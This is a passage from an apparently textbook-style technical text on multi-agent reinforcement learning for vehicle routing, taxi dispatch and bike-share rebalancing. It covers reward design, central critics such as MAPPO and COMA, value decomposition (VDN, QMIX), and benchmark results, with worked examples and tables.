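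That network was also an easier case, because the best route for each vehicle was also the best for everyone. Psarou and colleagues checked all 1,024 combinations of routes for the ten automated vehicles and found the same single equilibrium for weights from 0 to 100. Their proof assumes that any route switch that saves one vehicle time also saves the others time. This assumption does not hold in the example with roads A and B.

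The same study included a test on the network of Saint-Arnoult, where the user equilibrium and the system optimum differ. Ten of 111 vehicles were automated, and β was 0.3. Six of the ten had shorter trips with the social reward, but total travel time fell by only 5 seconds out of about 27,500, a drop smaller than the spread between runs.

No experiment in Ingolstadt separated these explanations. Psarou and colleagues report how the automated vehicles' route shares changed as β rose, but not why the new behaviour was worse. A useful test would be to continue training at β = 1 from the policies learned at β = 0.1. With exact rewards, a vehicle would change its route only if that lowered total travel time, so a slower result would point to noise or to vehicles changing routes at the same time.

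### When selfish drivers respond

The human drivers in Ingolstadt could not react, so their reactions cannot explain the poor results at higher weights. On a real road, human drivers might fill the space that social vehicles leave.

In the two-road example, suppose 40 of the 100 cars are automated with β = 1, and the other 60 have selfish human drivers. All 60 humans take the short road in 12 minutes, and the automated vehicles take the long one in 20. The total travel time is 1,520 minutes, close to the optimum of 1,500. The automated vehicles are no slower than when everyone was selfish, but each could save 7.8 minutes by acting selfishly and switching to the short road.

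On such parallel roads, the upper bound on total delay falls as the share of altruistic drivers grows. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) covers drivers who each choose one road and whose delays grow linearly with traffic. If a fraction s of them are fully altruistic, total delay in equilibrium is at most (4 − 2s)/(3 − s) times the minimum possible. That ratio is 1.33 with no altruists, 1.23 with 40% and 1 when everyone is altruistic.

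On other networks, a mixture of altruistic and selfish traffic can do worse than entirely selfish traffic. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) shows that this can happen even on networks with three links. For some classes of networks, the possible harm is greatest when half the traffic is selfish. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) identifies conditions under which a mixed population always does better than a selfish one. A fleet operator would therefore need to test a social reward on its own network, with human drivers who adapt.

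### Six objectives for an automated fleet

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2024) let human drivers adapt in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*. They simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör and replaced 377 of them with automated vehicles, each with its own deep Q-network. Only the automated vehicles learned for the first 3,000 days after the switch, then the human drivers learned alongside them for another 2,000. The table shows changes from the human-only period, averaged over three runs. A plus sign means faster travel.

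| Objective | What each vehicle tries to minimise | Automated vehicles | Human drivers | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own time | +4.57% | −0.70% | +0.96% |
| Collaborative | Half its own time, half the automated average | +4.28% | −0.71% | +0.86% |
| Competitive | Twice its own time, minus the human average | +4.59% | −0.75% | +0.93% |
| Social | Half its own time, half everyone's average | +4.21% | −0.66% | +0.87% |
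| Altruistic | Everyone's average | −23.06% | +0.27% | −7.06% |
| Malicious | Minus the human average | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

The social vehicles behaved almost like the selfish ones, probably because their reward counts other people's delays through averages. These averages cover vehicles that travel within five minutes of a vehicle's own start. If an average covers 250 vehicles, delaying one other driver by a minute raises it by only 1/250 of a minute, which is equivalent to a β of about 0.004 relative to the weight on the vehicle's own time.

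The altruistic objective is a team reward, since it contains only the average for everyone. The vehicles were trained to reduce that average but increased it instead, which suggests they failed to learn. Noise is a likely reason, because each vehicle had to detect its own small effect on an average over many trips. Akman and colleagues also found that the altruistic vehicles' rewards improved the least steadily during training.

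The malicious vehicles harmed human drivers but slowed themselves far more. They more often took the longest route, which has priority at a busy junction and can hold up traffic on the other routes.

### Charges that change what drivers earn

A platform can choose any training reward for cars it owns, but it cannot make human drivers care about the fleet. Paying drivers a difference reward would also be odd, because a driver whom others could replace would earn nothing. Shou and Di instead use charges to change drivers' income, and the drivers still maximise that income.

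In the smallest example, two drivers choose between a cell with a $7 request and a cell with a $3 request. Both go for the $7 request, with an expected income of $3.50 each, and the other passenger gets no car. If the platform deducts $1.10 from the larger fare, each driver's expected income from competing for it falls to (7 − 1.10)/2 = $2.95. One driver then does better by serving the $3 request, and both passengers get a car.

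A larger example has 100 drivers, 50 requests worth $10 in a busy cell and 20 worth $4.90 in a quiet one. Even with all 100 drivers in the busy cell, each expects $5, so nobody leaves and the platform serves only 71.4% of requests. Shou and Di add a service charge that rises with the surplus of drivers:

charge = α × (1 − requests/drivers)

The program searches for α in two loops. The inner loop trains the drivers with one value of α until their behaviour settles. The outer loop scores the result and uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate, to pick the next value. The score weights the share of requests served at 3/5 and keeping charges low at 2/5.

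By hand calculation, the best α is 0.58. Twenty drivers then move to the quiet cell, the platform serves every request, and the score rises from 0.83 to 0.93. The search found an α of 0.55 and a score of 0.90, which is the 8.4% improvement mentioned earlier. This score was slightly lower because the trained drivers chose at random. Each went to the quiet cell with a probability of about 20%, so exactly 20 of them went there only about one time in ten.

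Shou and Di also simulated a toll on taxis entering central Manhattan during the evening peak, with 12,000 yellow taxis and 5,000 green ones. Their score combined the share of taxis in the centre with the extra crowding on the subway. The best toll, $5.10, improved the score by 7.9%. It cut the share of taxis in the centre from 32% to 26%, but raised the extra subway crowding from 3.5% to 4.1% and reduced drivers' average income by about 5%.

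The best toll rose with the weight the planner gave to taxis in the centre. It was $4.20 at a weight of 1/10, $5.10 at 1/5, and close to $10, the highest toll allowed, at weights above 1/2. Training the drivers for a single toll took about 38 hours, so the outer loop could try only a few values.

### Learning how much zones should care about one another

With a fixed β, every vehicle gives the same weight to all the delay it causes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *CoopRide*, let the training program learn separate weights. Their agents are zones of a city, which match cars with requests and can send idle cars elsewhere. Zone i's reward is a weighted sum of the revenue in all zones:

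rewardᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ × revenueⱼ

The result is a local reward if zone i gives weight only to its own revenue, and a team reward if all the weights are equal. CoopRide uses a neural network to calculate the weights from the zone's current situation, so they can change during the day.

Training alternates between updating the policies and updating the weights. Each zone first updates its policy using its weighted reward. The program then calculates how a small change in the weights would have altered that update, and adjusts the weights in the direction that raises revenue for the whole city. Unlike a difference reward, this method doesn't need a simulation with a zone removed. But the weights apply to another zone's entire revenue, including the part that zone i cannot influence, so some of the noise remains.

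Wang and colleagues tested CoopRide in simulations built from order data for three cities, with 100 to 143 zones and 1,000 to 2,000 cars. In the table, revenue is scaled so that random dispatch scores 100, and the percentage is the share of requests served. The first row shows the best revenue and the best share among five earlier methods, and the two figures do not always come from the same method.

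| Method | Haikou | Chengdu | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier results | 120.62; 61.49% | 107.42; 62.05% | 105.10; 64.35% |
| CoopRide with a plain team reward | 120.49; 65.36% | 105.92; 65.73% | 106.75; 68.45% |
| CoopRide with learned weights | 124.71; 67.92% | 108.01; 69.75% | 110.97; 71.97% |

Compared with the plain team reward, the learned weights raised revenue by 2% to 4% and the share of requests served by 2.6 to 4.0 percentage points. The weights account for roughly half of CoopRide's lead in requests served. In Chengdu, CoopRide's revenue was only 0.5% higher than the best earlier method's.

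During training in Haikou, zones at first gave most weight to their own revenue, then to that of their neighbours, and later increasingly to that of distant zones. In New York, results got worse when Wang and colleagues limited how far away the weighted zones could be.

The information available to each zone mattered even more than the weights. CoopRide uses a graph neural network, which combines information from zones linked by past trips. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a simpler network that processed each zone separately, revenue fell to between 90 and 97, below random dispatch in all three cities.

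## Critics that see the whole fleet during training

CoopRide gives each zone's policy information about other zones. An operator can instead give fleet-wide information only to the critic, which is not used after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this arrangement, central training with separate execution, as a design principle rather than a single algorithm. Methods differ in what information the critic receives and how the actors use its estimates.

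A critic that sees the whole fleet suits a company that trains in a simulator, where a program can record every position and action. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), this approach depends on central infrastructure during training, which may not be feasible where privacy matters. Cars from competing manufacturers could face this problem.

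### A fixed environment for the critic

When truck 1 learns alone, its value for the harbour is −3(1 − p), where p is the probability that truck 2 goes to the museum, so this value changes whenever p does. A critic that receives both trucks' actions learns a value for each combination: −3 if both go to the harbour, −5 if both go to the museum and 0 if they split up. These values stay the same whatever truck 2 learns.

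Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, state the general argument. If the critic knows the state and every agent's action, the policies behind those actions add nothing to its prediction of the next state:

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π₁, …, πₙ) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ)

The right-hand side contains no policies, so it does not change when the agents learn. Old records remain usable because each one includes what the other agents did. MADDPG, the algorithm that Lowe and colleagues built on this idea, therefore keeps them in a replay memory. It trains a separate critic for each agent, so the agents can have different or opposed rewards.

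However, only the transitions and rewards are fixed. When one decision affects later ones, the critic's target is r + γQ(s′, a′), and the next joint action a′ depends on the current policies, so the critic still has to adjust as those policies change. For example, a morning delivery of bikes becomes more valuable if truck 2 learns to make good use of them in the evening.

The actors benefit less than the critic from the fixed environment. Truck 1 controls only its own action and may not observe where truck 2 is heading, so its updates average over truck 2's choices. The harbour's average value is still −3(1 − p), and truck 1's best action still switches at p = 3/8. Even if the critic's estimates of all four values are exact, truck 1 cannot use them on the road.

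### MAPPO: one value for the whole fleet

MAPPO combines a central critic with the clipped updates of IPPO. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tests it on four sets of cooperative games. MAPPO follows the same training steps as IPPO, except that it computes the advantages from the team reward and the central critic.

MAPPO's critic takes no actions as input, so the argument by Lowe and colleagues does not apply to it. V(s) averages over everything the agents might do and changes whenever a policy changes. MAPPO relies instead on keeping policy changes small. Yu and colleagues recommend a clipping parameter below 0.2 and, on difficult tasks, at most ten passes through each batch. With 15 passes, MAPPO consistently learned worse policies on the StarCraft maps they examined. They suspect that large updates make the environment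 too unstable for the other agents, but they did not test this explanation separately.

The critic's input also affected performance. A list of all agents' observations, which grows with the team, worked badly on maps with many units. A shorter summary of the whole battle worked better but left out details about individual units, such as which actions were available to them. The best inputs combined the summary with the observations of the agent whose policy was being updated. The critic for a car would similarly receive citywide supply and demand plus the car's own position and passengers, rather than the sensor readings of a thousand cars.

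With a team reward, MAPPO's basic advantage does not separate one vehicle's contribution from another's. If both trucks choose at random, V is the average of −3, −5, 0 and 0, which is −2. When both drive to the harbour, each gets an advantage of −3 − (−2) = −1. If a third truck across town makes an unusual mistake at the same time and loses 20 rentals, the advantage falls to −21 for all three, although the first two trucks did nothing different.

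### COMA: comparing an action with its alternatives

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, designed COMA to solve this credit assignment problem. Its critic estimates Q(s, a), the value of the full joint action. For agent i, the program subtracts the average value of all the actions that agent could have taken, weighted by its policy, while holding the other agents' actions fixed:

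Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | oᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, and the sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ. Suppose truck 1 goes to the harbour with probability 0.6 and to the museum with probability 0.4. If truck 2 has gone to the harbour, the average is 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 0 = −1.8. Truck 1's advantage is −3 − (−1.8) = −1.2 for the harbour and 0 − (−1.8) = 1.8 for the museum.

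| Truck 2's action | Value if truck 1 chooses harbour | Value if truck 1 chooses museum | Average for truck 1 | Advantage of harbour | Advantage of museum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | −3 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| Museum | 0 | −5 | −2.0 | +2.0 | −3.0 |

The third truck's mistake would lower every value in a row by 20, including the average, so truck 1's advantages would stay the same.

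COMA's advantage resembles a difference reward in which the default action is truck 1's own average behaviour. It needs no extra simulations because the critic estimates what would have happened if truck 1 had acted differently, but its accuracy depends on those estimates. The critic takes the other trucks' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each of truck 1's actions. With four London trucks, it needs 165 outputs instead of 741 million.

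Subtracting the average does not bias the policy update. The average, b, does not depend on which action the agent took, so its expected contribution is

b Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = b ∇ Σ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

In StarCraft battles, Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with versions that lacked some of its parts. They also tested a hand-written rule under which units moved into range and attacked one enemy at a time. The table shows the average percentage of battles won when units had a limited field of view.

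| Method | Three marines | Five marines | Five wraiths | Mixed team of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local critic, V | 47 | 63 | 18 | 27 |
| Local critic, Q | 56 | 58 | 57 | 19 |
| Central critic, V | 83 | 67 | 65 | 36 |
| Central critic, Q minus V | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |
| Hand-written rule | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |

The central critics did better than the local ones, and COMA's baseline improved results further. But with the mixed team, the hand-written rule beat COMA by 16 points. Foerster and colleagues also found that exploring as a team, rather than centralising the critic, was the main obstacle to using more agents. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) writes that COMA has been very influential but is not widely used, since newer methods tend to outperform it.

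### Do central critics only add noise?

In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) questioned whether central critics help agents cooperate at all. They proved that central and local critics give the actors the same expected update once both have learned the correct values for the current policies. The updates from a central critic vary at least as much as those from a local critic.

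The truck example shows why. Suppose truck 2 chooses each station with probability 1/2. From the table above, the central critic's advantage for the harbour is −1.2 or +2.0, depending on truck 2's choice, with an average of 0.4. A local critic averages over truck 2's choices, so its values are −1.5 for the harbour and −2.5 for the museum. Truck 1's average value is 0.6 × (−1.5) + 0.4 × (−2.5) = −1.9, so the advantage of the harbour is always 0.4. The two critics give the harbour the same average advantage, but some updates from the central critic make truck 1 less likely to choose it.

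For the same reason, a central critic does not prevent relative overgeneralisation. In the climbing game, the critic can learn that the best joint plan is worth 11. But if truck 2 chooses at random, truck 1's updates for plan 1 use 11, −30 and 0 equally often, which still average −6.3. Lyu and colleagues ran each method 50 times, and agents with either kind of critic settled on plan 3, which earns 5. A single controller choosing for both agents always found the plan worth 11.

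Central and local critics performed similarly in most of the larger tests. Where they differed, local critics were usually more reliable. In one maze, two agents should each have taken a different path, but with a central critic both learned to take the longer one. In navigation tasks where agents had to avoid collisions, those trained with local critics consistently reached good solutions, while those trained with central critics had trouble in some runs. These tasks are closer to traffic than the climbing game is, although the agents were simple simulated particles.

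A central critic can also add bias if it receives only the current state and not what each agent has observed so far. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such a critic can mislead actors that observe only part of the state. Suppose a car edges forward to see past a parked van. The car gains useful information, but the critic's input already includes what is behind the van, so the critic may give the car no credit for looking. Lyu and colleagues recommend critics that receive both the state and the agents' past observations. These critics avoid the bias but can make updates even noisier.

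The main reply to this criticism is that, in practice, critics never finish learning the correct values. When truck 2 changes its policy, a local critic has to relearn its average from noisy results, while a central critic's values for joint actions may need little or no correction. Lyu and colleagues accept this and describe a trade-off in which central critics are likely to have less biased estimates but produce noisier policy updates.

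The results of Yu and colleagues support the reply in some games. IPPO and MAPPO performed similarly on most StarCraft maps, but when 27 units fought 30, MAPPO won 94% of battles and IPPO 70%. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, MAPPO's lead grew with the number of players:

| Players | MAPPO, average score | IPPO, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 |
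| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 |

In Hanabi, MAPPO's critic could see each player's own cards, which are hidden from that player. The gain may therefore come partly from this extra information rather than from better coordination among more players. Neither side of the argument tested a fleet of hundreds of cars, where a central critic has more to learn and its updates could become much noisier. Evaluating the cars together may also help little if most of them seldom affect one another.

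### Taxi dispatch in Manhattan

*Global Rewards in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppe, Enders and colleagues, 2023) adapts COMA to dispatch a simulated fleet of automated taxis. Demand comes from 2015 New York taxi records, with one hour for each weekday. Every minute, the operator accepts or rejects a batch of new requests. Passengers wait at most five minutes, and rejected requests disappear. Each kilometre with a passenger earns $5.00, and each kilometre driven costs $4.50.

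An agent here is a possible pairing of one car with one request, rather than a car. All pairings use the same actor network, which estimates the probability of accepting the match. A central matching algorithm then chooses the assignments with the highest total score, giving each car at most one new request and each request at most one car. The actor sees the state of the whole fleet, so this study tests credit assignment more than separate execution.

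An earlier version of the algorithm gave each pairing a local reward, the profit from its own trip. A profitable trip can still hurt the fleet if it takes a car to a zone that already has too many. Hoppe and colleagues therefore trained the critic on the whole fleet's profit and tried to add COMA's baseline.

### How the value term cancels

They used soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards a policy for keeping some randomness, measured by its entropy. In the version for discrete actions, training reduces this loss for each agent:

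J = Σ π(a) [ α log π(a) − Q(a) ]

In this formula, α sets how much randomness matters. If accepting a match is worth 8, rejecting it is worth 5 and α is 1, the loss is lowest when the agent accepts with a probability of about 95%.

COMA's baseline is b = Σ π(a) Q(a). Using Q(a) − b in place of Q(a) gives

J = Σ π(a) [ α log π(a) − Q(a) + b ]

= α Σ π(a) log π(a) − Σ π(a) Q(a) + b Σ π(a)

= α Σ π(a) log π(a) − b + b

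= α Σ π(a) log π(a)

The last step works because the probabilities add up to 1. The values have disappeared, leaving only the entropy term. That term is lowest when every action is equally likely, so the agent would learn to accept half of all matches, whatever they were worth.

In the SAC loss, the baseline changes with the policy, and its gradient cancels the gradient of the value term. Ordinary COMA avoids this because it updates the policy from the action taken and treats the advantage as a fixed number.

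Hoppe and colleagues tried two other baselines. The first weights all actions equally, which gives (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 in the example. The second weights them by the probabilities from a slowly updated copy of the actor. They expected the first to work better early in training, when the copy is still poor, and the second to work better later, so their combined method gradually shifts from the first to the second.

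Both baselines prevent the cancellation because neither depends on the actor's current parameters. For the same reason, b Σ π(a) is a constant with zero gradient, so with exact calculations the actor's update is the same as in SAC with a plain team reward and no baseline. The changed baselines repair the loss but add no credit assignment. Differences between these versions probably reflect separately tuned learning rates and chance variation between runs.

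### Switching from local to team reward

The team reward worked for small fleets but became unreliable as they grew. With 18 or 24 cars, a third of the runs failed to learn a reasonable policy, and the successful ones needed about ten times as many training steps as the local-reward version. With 100 cars, no run succeeded. Larger fleets also have more pairings, about 430 with 18 cars and 570 with 24, so each pairing has less influence on total profit and that influence is harder for the critic to detect.

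A fixed mixture of local and team rewards also failed with 100 cars. Hoppe and colleagues instead combined two losses and changed their weights during training:

J = (1 − κ) J_local + κ J_team

The weight κ rises from 0 to 1, so the actor learns first from local rewards and later from the team reward. Separate critics learn both kinds of value from the start. Raising κ quickly early in training usually worked best. For example, when κ is the completed fraction of training raised to the power 0.25, the team reward has a weight of 0.56 after a tenth of training. The 100-car fleet needed a slower increase, with a power of 0.5.

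This schedule worked in every fleet. The next table compares its average profit with those of the local-reward version and a greedy rule. The greedy rule takes requests in order and gives each profitable one to the available car that would earn the most from it.

| Zones and cars | Gain over local rewards | Gain over greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 zones, 15 cars | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 11 zones, 6 cars | −0.2% | 2.8% |
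| 11 zones, 18 cars | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| 11 zones, 24 cars | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 38 zones, 100 cars | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The gains over local rewards reached about 2% on average and 6% on single dates. With 6 and 18 cars, the difference was not statistically significant. The 100-car test used only every twentieth request so the problem would fit the available hardware.

After training with the schedule, the 24-car fleet rejected 15.5% of profitable requests, compared with 17.6% under local rewards, and was more reluctant to send cars to crowded zones. But it seemed worse at turning down one request to serve a better one soon afterwards. Hoppe and colleagues suggest that mixing the two rewards may have weakened its ability to anticipate demand.

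*One Step is Enough* (2025), which cites the Manhattan study, applies one-step policy optimisation to matching cars with orders.

### The URB benchmark

*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) compares learning algorithms for route choice on real street networks. The benchmark includes 29 networks, 28 from the Paris region and one from Ingolstadt, each with realistic trips. The main experiment used Saint-Arnoult (the smallest, with 222 drivers), Provins, and Ingolstadt (1,035 drivers).

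Human drivers first learned their routes for 200 simulated days. Automated vehicles then replaced 40% of them and trained for 6,000 days while the remaining humans kept to their routes. The researchers tested the trained policies for another 100 days. They ran each algorithm three times and compared it with choosing routes at random and with always taking the route that would be quickest on empty roads.

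The table shows average travel times in minutes from the best run. The first number in each cell is for automated vehicles and the second is for all vehicles. Like MAPPO, QMIX trains centrally, but it combines the vehicles' individual values into a team value.

| Method | Saint-Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only, before the change | – / 3.15 | – / 2.80 | – / 4.21 |
| Fixed shortest route | 3.01 / 3.15 | 2.76 / 2.81 | 4.37 / 4.29 |
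| QMIX | 3.12 / 3.20 | 3.14 / 2.96 | 4.55 / 4.36 |
| MAPPO | 3.43 / 3.32 | 3.03 / 2.92 | 4.81 / 4.44 |
| IPPO | 3.34 / 3.28 | 2.92 / 2.88 | 4.72 / 4.40 |
| IQL | 3.49 / 3.34 | 3.03 / 2.92 | 4.80 / 4.45 |
| Random route | 3.58 / 3.38 | 3.04 / 2.93 | 4.81 / 4.45 |

QMIX was the only learning algorithm to beat the human baseline, and it did so only in Saint-Arnoult, in two of its three runs. Its best time there was less than two seconds shorter than the human average, and traffic as a whole became slower. The human average covers all drivers, including those who never switched to automated vehicles, so such a small gap could be partly due to which drivers switched.

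The fixed shortest-route rule beat every learning algorithm in all three towns, for automated vehicles and for traffic as a whole. It needed no training, whereas training QMIX for 6,000 days took about 15.5 hours of computing time in Saint-Arnoult and 152.5 hours in Ingolstadt. Akman and colleagues extended QMIX's training to 20,000 days without making it more effective. They also replaced every driver in Saint-Arnoult with an automated vehicle, and again no learning algorithm beat the shortest-route rule.

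MAPPO did little better than random choice in Provins and Ingolstadt. Akman and colleagues suspect that its central critic handled the large amount of network-wide information poorly. This would fit the StarCraft results, where long observation lists also worked badly, but the benchmark did not test different critic inputs.

IPPO did better than MAPPO in all three towns, but the two were trained on different rewards, so this does not show that local critics are better for routing. MAPPO and QMIX received a group reward based on the fleet's travel time, while IPPO and IQL received a selfish reward based on each vehicle's own trip. The group reward matches the fleet average in the table more closely, but it is noisier for a single vehicle, especially among the 414 automated vehicles in Ingolstadt. A fairer test would give MAPPO and IPPO the same reward.

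The poor results also do not prove that independent learners cannot handle these networks. In the later Ingolstadt study by Psarou and colleagues, selfish independent learners became faster than the drivers they had replaced. But those learners trained for longer and were compared with those drivers' earlier times, so the results are not directly comparable with the benchmark's.

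## Bike trucks that share a reward and act at different times

QMIX, the only learning algorithm to beat the human baseline anywhere in the URB benchmark, is a value decomposition method. It learns one value per agent and combines them into an estimate for the whole team. Such methods are built for a team reward, like the one the bike trucks share. After training, each truck needs only its own value network to choose the action with the highest value.

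### A team value built from one value per truck

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), which Peter Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, simply add the values up:

Q_team(s, a) = Q₁(s, a₁) + … + Qₙ(s, aₙ)

Suppose two trucks work in distant districts. A good delivery by truck 1 saves four rentals and a poor one saves none, while a good delivery by truck 2 saves six and a poor one saves one. The training program receives only the team total, which is 10, 5, 6 or 1 depending on the combination. Truck 1's choice changes the total by four whatever truck 2 does, so a sum of one value per truck can fit all four totals exactly, with values of 4 and 0 for truck 1 and 6 and 1 for truck 2. Values of 5 and 1 for truck 1 and 5 and 0 for truck 2 would fit equally well and lead to the same choices.

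The program trains all the networks together by moving Q_team towards the team's Q-learning target, r + γ max Q_team(s′, a′). For truck 1, this amounts to moving Q₁ towards the target minus the other trucks' current values. If a third truck across town loses 20 rentals through a mistake, that truck's own value for the action can fall to account for the loss, leaving truck 1's value roughly unchanged. VDN therefore does some credit assignment without simulating the day again with a truck removed.

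QMIX, from Tabish Rashid and colleagues, replaces the sum with a mixing network f, whose shape can change with the state:

Q_team(s, a) = f( Q₁(s, a₁), …, Qₙ(s, aₙ); s ), with ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every truck i

The condition on the right makes the mixing monotonic, meaning that raising one truck's value can never lower the team value. Using only non-negative weights on the trucks' values can enforce this.

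Monotonic mixing lets the trucks choose their actions separately. If truck 1 switches to the action with its own highest value while the other trucks keep theirs, Q₁ rises or stays the same, so Q_team cannot fall. The same is true for each of the other trucks, so no joint action has a higher Q_team than the one in which every truck takes its own best action. The four London trucks can therefore find the highest Q_team without comparing all their joint actions. The training program uses the same method to compute its targets.

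The resulting joint action is best only according to the learned value, and some team rewards cannot be expressed as a sum or monotonic mix of the trucks' individual values.

### Two stations that each need one truck

Suppose the harbour and museum each need one truck, and the team earns 1 if the trucks go to different places and 0 if they go to the same place. Adding a separate value for each truck's choice cannot reproduce these payoffs. The two plans that separate the trucks together use each truck's harbour value and museum value once, and so do the two plans that send them to the same place. A sum would therefore give both pairs of plans the same total, but the true totals are 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

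Monotonic mixing also fails. If truck 1's value for the harbour is at least as high as its value for the museum, the joint value of sending it to the harbour can't be lower than that of sending it to the museum, wherever truck 2 goes. But when truck 2 is at the harbour, the true payoff is 0 if truck 1 joins it and 1 if truck 1 goes to the museum. If truck 1's value for the museum is higher, the same contradiction appears when truck 2 is at the museum.

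The table shows the closest fits, measured by squared error, when the trucks have tried all four joint actions equally often.

| Truck 1, truck 2 | True payoff | Best sum | Monotonic fit A | Monotonic fit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, museum | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Museum, harbour | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Harbour, harbour | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Museum, museum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

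Fits A and B have the same total error. In A, truck 1 prefers the harbour and truck 2 prefers the museum, so they separate and earn 1. In B, both prefer the harbour and collide. QMIX may therefore select a good joint action even though it cannot represent the payoffs, but the fit alone does not guarantee it.

More training can help because the trucks stop trying all plans equally often. Suppose truck 1 favours the harbour and truck 2 the museum, and each goes to the other station on 5% of its trips. Truck 1's harbour trips then succeed 95% of the time and its museum trips 5% of the time, so even a plain sum learns to keep the trucks apart. The sum also gives the swapped plan a value of about −0.8, although that plan would earn 1. This error does no harm as long as the trucks keep to their current plan.

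The climbing game is harder. When both trucks explore at random, the best-fitting sum ranks each truck's plans by their average payoffs, as independent learners do, so both trucks start out preferring plan 3.

### Actions that last different lengths of time

So far, the trucks have made their choices at the same time. In a real city, one truck may be unloading 20 bikes while another makes a two-minute trip, so they need new instructions at different times.

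If an action lasts k time steps, a learner can collect the rewards along the way and discount each by when it arrives:

target = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k max Q(s′, a′)

With γ = 0.9, a three-step trip that saves 2, 0 and 4 rentals and ends in a state worth 5 has a target of 2 + 0 + 3.24 + 3.645, or about 8.9. If the program added up the rentals and discounted only the final state's value, by one step, the target would be 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5.

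Discounting once per decision instead of once per time step can reverse the ranking of two choices. Suppose a short delivery takes one step and saves three rentals, while a long one takes three steps and saves six, all in the last step. Three short deliveries save nine rentals in the time of one long delivery. With a discount factor of 0.9 per time step, short deliveries repeated indefinitely are worth 30 and long ones about 18. If the same factor is applied once per decision, the long deliveries appear to be worth 60, twice as much as the short ones.

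Fixed planning periods avoid some of this bookkeeping but distort the problem. If each truck visits one station per half hour, a truck that finishes in 12 minutes waits for 18. Totals for each period also hide the order of events. Suppose a station is empty at 8:00. If one customer returns a bike at 8:05 and another wants one at 8:10, the second customer gets the bike. If they come in the opposite order, the operator loses a rental, though the half-hour totals are the same. Shorter periods reduce these errors, but Liang and colleagues point out that the optimisation model may then become too large to solve, and the trucks may not have time to reach distant stations within one period.

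### A simulator that moves from event to event

Liang and colleagues remove the fixed periods. Their simulator keeps a list of upcoming events in time order. Each event is a customer wanting a bike, a customer returning one, or a truck loading or unloading a single bike. The simulator carries out the earliest event, updates the stock and moves to the next. A successful rental adds a later return at the destination to the list. If that station is full when the customer arrives, the customer leaves the bike at the nearest station with a free dock, and the simulator counts one lost return.

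Whenever a truck arrives at a station, a deep Q-network chooses a target stock of 10%, 50% or 90% of the station's docks and the truck's next station. The reward for this decision covers only the time until any truck next reaches a station, which may be before the first truck has finished loading. The decision's estimated value includes later effects through the value of the next state, even though a different truck acts in that state.

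This works because all the trucks use one network that takes the state of the whole fleet as input. With 60 possible destinations and three stock levels, the network compares up to 180 actions per decision. Liang and colleagues also forbid two trucks from heading to the same station, so the harbour and museum collision cannot happen.

Liang and colleagues apply a discount of 0.99 per decision rather than per minute. A rental lost after 100 decisions by the fleet counts for about 0.37 of one lost at the start, compared with 0.61 after 50 decisions. Since all the rewards are losses, the trucks have a slight incentive to make many stops. In training, the number of stops in a morning rose from about 50 to 100. Liang and colleagues attribute the increase to better coverage of the stations, and the discount may have contributed. In testing, they count every lost rental and return equally.

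The first version of the study, from early 2024, simulated mornings from 7 to 11 with four trucks that could each carry 40 bikes. A generator based on Montreal trip and weather data produced 100 days for training and 50 for testing. There were two 60-station networks, one with a single busy centre and one with two. The table shows the average number of lost rentals and returns per morning.

| Method | One centre | Two centres |
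|---|---|---|
| Overnight rebalancing only | 112.82 | 82.12 |
| Optimised plan, 60-minute periods | 56.78 | 75.32 |
| Optimised plan, 30-minute periods | 44.76 | 36.72 |
| Learned policy | 35.12 | 29.54 |
| Learned policy, 5% of actions random | 42.69 | 31.05 |

The learned policy lost about 22% less demand than the half-hour plan in the first network and 20% less in the second. The half-hour plan allowed at most 32 station visits in a morning, so some of the gain probably came from letting the trucks keep moving. The optimisation model also fixed its plan in advance from average demand, while the learned policy responded to actual stock levels. An optimiser that recalculated its plan during the morning would have been a stronger baseline.

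The result also depends on the design of the neural network. When the output layer used a different activation function, the exponential linear unit, the learned policy lost 50.13 rentals and returns in the one-centre network, more than the half-hour plan did. In the two-centre network, the same version lost 26.76, the fewest of all.

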